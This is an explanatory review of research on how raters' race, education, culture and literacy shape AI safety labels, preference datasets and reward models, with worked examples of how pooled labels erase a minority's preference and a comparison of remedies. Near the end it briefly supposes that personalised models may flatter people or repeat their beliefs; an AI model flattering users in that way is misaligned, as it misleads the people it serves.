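The most detailed evidence on safety comes from DICES, a collection of safety labels. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers then dropped 19 raters for careless work. In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues,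 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters (about 16 of 23) called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters (about 9 of 25). The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

A safety expert's label differed from the lay majority's on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority of lay raters said "safe".

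Some apparent differences in values between groups may come from mistakes in filling out the form. Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" labeled it unsafe. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would label about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe, so a group that found the form confusing would seem unusually strict.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found social media comments. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different labels. The team chose half of the comments because earlier raters were likely to disagree about them, so ordinary chatbot answers would probably divide people less.

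Raters in D3CODE could also say that they did not understand a comment. North Americans did so 6% of the time and people in sub-Saharan Africa 2%. The African raters seem unlikely to have understood English-language internet comments better. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, which would be a problem for any project that relies on an "I don't know" key. The entry requirement, a high level of reading and writing in English, may also have selected unusually fluent people in Africa.

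*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes two other collections of preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment. PRISM has 1,396 users in 38 countries, who scored answers from 21 models from 1 to 100. Community Alignment has 3,196 users in five countries, who picked the best of four answers from a single model. Both were meant to include a varied group of users, but 65% of PRISM's users are white and only 6% live in Africa.

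These collections are better for training reward models than for measuring how groups differ, because people mostly asked their own questions. If farmers prefer shorter answers than teachers do, it may be because the farmers asked simpler questions. Ready-made opening questions let researchers compare different people's choices directly, but Community Alignment gave users one only about 2% of the time.

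### What education predicts

POPQUORN is a set of labels from 1,484 Americans who matched the country's population by sex, age and race. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) used it to compare people with different levels of education. The table shows how people with degrees differed from people whose highest qualification was from high school, after adjustment for age, race and gender.

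| Task | College degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how offensive a comment is (1 to 5) | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Rating how polite an email is (1 to 5) | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Answering questions about a passage (0 to 1) | +0.03 | +0.06 |

The differences in offensiveness could easily be due to chance. The difference in politeness is clearer but small. When other participants rewrote emails to make them more polite, the average rating rose by 0.8, more than five times that difference. Age mattered more than education on both scales, with gaps between age groups of up to 0.5 points for offensiveness and 0.3 for politeness.

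The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the analysis adjusted for differences between emails but not between raters, who each rated 50 emails. If raters' personal habits explain 20% of the variation, the true margins would be about three times as wide. The politeness result would still hold, but the smaller effects on reading comprehension would be less certain.

Other evidence on education is mixed. Aroyo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Al Kuwatly and colleagues in which raters' education, age and first language significantly affected how well models detected abusive language. In the DICES data, Homan and colleagues found that education was largely unrelated to safety labels, except among Indigenous raters, who had about three times the odds of calling a conversation unsafe if they had not gone beyond high school. This exception could be chance, because there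 were only 10 Indigenous raters and the uncertainty range runs from 0.8 to 16 times.

These comparisons are mostly between people with a high-school education and people with more. If those two groups agree about what is offensive, that is weak evidence that someone who never went to school would agree too.

### Why the group adds little once the person is known

Homan and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in safety labels they could explain. The identities of the rater and the conversation together explained 59%. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%.

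Groups may still differ noticeably despite this comparison, because a model that includes each rater's strictness already accounts for the part of it associated with age or race. Similarly, if you already know someone's height, knowing their sex doesn't help you predict it, even though men are taller on average.

Group characteristics without the individual's identity explained about 28%. This overestimates what demographics explain, because it includes the effect of the data collection phase, and one phase had more harmful conversations than the others. The two models also seem to cover slightly different people, since the second probably left out the 44 raters who did not report their race.

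Two people from the same group can differ a great deal, so a few raters can't represent "low-literacy women", however carefully a team selects them. But group differences can still affect a reward model, because it is usually trained without information about who gave each label and learns from the average of all the labels.

### Does the reward model learn the difference?

Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small reward model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the users. They compared how well the model predicted people's choices when those choices were in the training data and when they were left out. A large gap suggests that the model memorised the choices without learning a rule that predicts them.

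In Community Alignment, the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, who were about 14% of the English-speaking users. This is the closest evidence so far that reward models serve less-educated raters poorly. The researchers found no difference between these people and other users in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed.

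However, about nine in ten of these users came from a second round of recruitment that aimed to include less-educated people, so anything unusual about that round could explain the result. The effect may also be modest, because all the information about users, on its own, explained only 3% of the variation in how well the models predicted unseen choices.

Even without the recruitment problem, the result could have two explanations. The less-educated users may have shared preferences that the reward model missed, or their choices may have been noisier. Either would make their choices hard to predict and force the model to memorise them. Training a separate reward model on some of these users and testing it on the rest would help distinguish the two explanations.

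In PRISM, users' characteristics mattered modestly, and less than which model had written an answer, how strongly the user preferred it, and how long and complex it was. The reward models tended to score longer answers higher and had to memorise cases where people chose shorter ones. This is a concern for a phone service, because if listeners are a small part of the training data and often choose the shorter answer, the reward model may memorise their choices as exceptions and keep rewarding length.

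A model can predict ratings better if it has information about the rater. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that receives the text and the rater's identity and demographic group, and sends this information to specialised parts of the network. It is similar to a reward model, but predicts individual ratings. Across five datasets, it did best where raters disagreed a lot and their demographics helped to predict their ratings. It beat every alternative in every demographic group on a large set of toxicity ratings, but did worse than a general language model on the DICES safety labels.

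In most of these tests, 85% to 92% of the raters also appeared in the training data, so the model had already learned their habits. The overlap was only 40% for the toxicity ratings, so that result is the most encouraging for new raters.

Starting from a finished chatbot may also make a group's preferences harder to learn. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared the patterns of activity inside small language models as they processed answers that people had chosen or rejected. On widely used preference datasets, the average patterns for the two kinds of answers were up to 40% further apart after alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. On PRISM, the raw model separated chosen from rejected answers, but the aligned model separated them much less or not at all.

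Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that aligned models make poor judges for people whose preferences differ from those in the original training. This is plausible but uncertain, because the averages can move closer together without the model losing the information. The separation may also have little to do with culture, since Verhoeven and colleagues found that PRISM preferences depend heavily on which model wrote the answer. The separation in the raw model may instead reflect the style of the better models. A team could check this by using only pairs in which the same model wrote both answers.

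### Does the finished model behave differently?

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to questions related to gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were unpleasant. Men rated them as 18% less toxic than women did. Black raters found them 44% more emotionally aware than White raters did, and conservatives about 27% more than liberals.

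The team then trained seven small models separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers.

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Average difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
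| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Each of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01 or less). The toxicity gap between models trained on women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of the effect of training on everyone's ratings, which lowered toxicity by 0.242. The emotional awareness gap between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings is more than half the effect of training on everyone's ratings, which raised emotional awareness by 0.083.

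The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes the model's behaviour, but not which group's model is better. Black raters had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, may rate emotional awareness more as White liberals do. Its 85% agreement with human experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts could have the same leaning. A fair test would have each group rate both models' answers. Any project that trains a model on low-literacy raters' labels should do this too, because an LLM judge might mark the model down for the plain, short answers its users want.

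Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, by 0.158 when they used only the majority rating, and by 0.039 when they kept only the answers on which all raters agreed.

The last figure is unsurprising, since raters agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, which left little to train on. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both produce one label per answer. An average keeps some of a single rater's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. A project should therefore avoid reducing its labels to a majority vote before training.

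The study found evidence that raters' gender, politics and race affect the model's behaviour, but it did not compare raters by education. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with low-literacy raters.

### How a minority's preference disappears

Suppose that answer X is a long, detailed explanation of a farm loan and answer Y is a short one. Ninety percent of raters are readers, who choose X with probability 0.7. The other ten percent are low-literacy listeners, who choose X with probability 0.2. If everyone gives the same number of labels, X wins 65% of the time:

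0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

The usual formula converts this into a score for X that is 0.62 higher than Y's. The listeners' labels alone would have put Y ahead by 1.39. The reward model does not record that one group strongly preferred Y, and training will push the chatbot towards X for everyone. The listeners would have to supply 40% of the labels for the two answers to tie.

Now suppose a poor interface reverses 30% of the listeners' labels, perhaps because the software mishears them. Their apparent preference for X becomes:

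0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The listeners clearly want the short answer, Y, but they now look nearly indifferent. The team would need about six times as many labels to show that the listeners prefer Y at all, and the listeners would have to supply 62.5% of all the labels to produce a tie.

If the team knows the error rate from checking a sample of recorded replies, it can correct for the errors on average. It subtracts 0.3 from 0.38 and divides by 0.4, which gives 0.2 again. But the correction multiplies the random error by 2.5, so it works only with many labels. Fixing the interface is better.

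Real differences in taste could also produce the same 0.38. If seven in ten listeners choose X with probability 0.2 and the other three choose it with probability 0.8, the average is 0.38. Replaying the pairs to the same listeners would distinguish the two cases. They would repeat their own choice about 68% of the time if their tastes differed in this way, but only about 53% if the software were reversing labels at random.

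### What could protect the minority

The next table compares several remedies on the original example, with no reversed labels. It shows how often each group would get its preferred answer if the finished model always gave the answer its training favours.

| Approach | Answer given | Readers satisfied | Listeners satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all labels | X to everyone | 70% | 20% |
| Count the two groups equally | Y to everyone | 30% | 80% |
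| Train a model for each group | X to readers, Y to listeners | 70% | 80% |
| Protect the worst-off group | X and Y half the time each | 50% | 50% |
| Model each individual | Each person's own favourite | 70–100% | 80–100% |

Reweighting is the easiest method to set up. If listeners are half of a service's users but only a tenth of its raters, the team can count each listener's label nine times. This reduces precision, since 1,000 labels weighted this way carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. Reweighting also magnifies errors. With the reversed labels from the example, X would get 54% of the weighted vote, and the listeners would lose again. Because everyone still gets the same answer, reweighting only changes which group gets the answer it likes less. Someone has to decide how much each group's satisfaction counts, and that decision is easiest to justify when the weights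 match each group's share of the people who will use the service.

A separate model for each group satisfies both groups in the example, but each model needs enough labels. To reduce the number people must provide, Galatolo and Beloucif trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. Models trained on the larger set did better than models trained on just the 500 pairs. They tested the method on widely used English datasets, so its value for an unusual group is unproven. On one of those datasets, the classifier was right only about 60% of the time. Any bias in the first 500 labels would also spread to the rest.

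The more serious objection to group models is stereotyping. A service would have to decide who "reads little" and then give those people shorter or simpler answers, including the one listener in five who wanted the detailed version. A group can also represent its members poorly: within each of Ali and colleagues' six groups, raters' agreement on toxicity (alpha) was only between 0.33 and 0.44. It would be better to train one model for phone calls and another for text, so that the answers people get depend on how they contact the service. Callers could also ask for more detail.

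Ali and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a method that aims to help whichever group the model serves worst. In the example, it would alternate between X and Y, raising the listeners' satisfaction from 20% to 50% and lowering the readers' from 70% to 50%. Because there are nine times as many readers, average satisfaction would fall from 65% to 50%. Defenders can reply that an average is a poor measure of fairness when the same people always lose. The example is also harsher on the method than reality, since a real model might find a third answer that both groups like. But the method depends on correctly identifying the worst-served group. With reversed labels, the listeners would seem satisfied with X 38% of the time instead of 20%. If a third group were satisfied 30% of the time, training would protect that group instead of the listeners.

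Modelling individuals avoids assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike, and Homan and colleagues' results suggest that individual differences matter a lot. But it is the most demanding approach, because a new caller has no history and the service has to guess her preferences until it has learned them. It also has to store a profile that may reveal her health or debts. On a shared phone, it might learn a husband's preferences and apply them to his wife. Personal models may also flatter people or repeat what they already believe.

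Xu and colleagues tried another way to fill gaps: they had a language model predict the ratings that people from particular demographic groups might give. The predictions matched real people's ratings moderately well. Using this method to stand in for low-literacy raters would be very risky, because people who can't write have contributed little to the text that language models learn from. The model would mostly repeat what educated people have written about them.

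Developers should not use any of these remedies to decide factual questions. If listeners prefer a medical answer that leaves out the danger signs, the developer should write a short, kind answer that includes them.

### No dataset records literacy itself

None of the datasets above records whether a rater can easily read a short passage in her own language. DICES, POPQUORN, PRISM and Community Alignment record raters' education. PRISM also records self-reported English proficiency, but that doesn't measure how well someone reads Hindi or Swahili. D3CODE used reading ability only to decide which raters to admit.

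POPQUORN comes closest to linking raters' reading comprehension to their judgments, because 459 of its participants answered questions about passages they had read. But different people did each of the four tasks, so nobody can check whether those who understood the passages poorly also judged offensiveness or politeness differently.

Comparing raters by education can hide a large effect of literacy. Suppose that readers choose X 70% of the time and non-readers 20%, and that one in ten people with little schooling can't read, while everyone with more schooling can. People with little schooling would then choose X 65% of the time, only 5 points below people with more schooling. A study would need roughly 1,400 independent labels from each education group to have a good chance of detecting the 5-point gap. Finding no difference by education therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of literacy.

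New projects will have to collect the information themselves, because reweighting the existing data can't account for people who were never in the sample. A team that already tests raters' reading with a card can store the result with each label, along with whether the rater read or heard the answers and whether she replied by voice or keypad. It should also keep every individual label so that others can compare groups or model disagreement later.

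Publishing all of this could expose raters, because in a small village someone's age, sex, language and reading result may be enough to identify them. The team could publish only broad age bands and regions, and let researchers apply for access to the rest.
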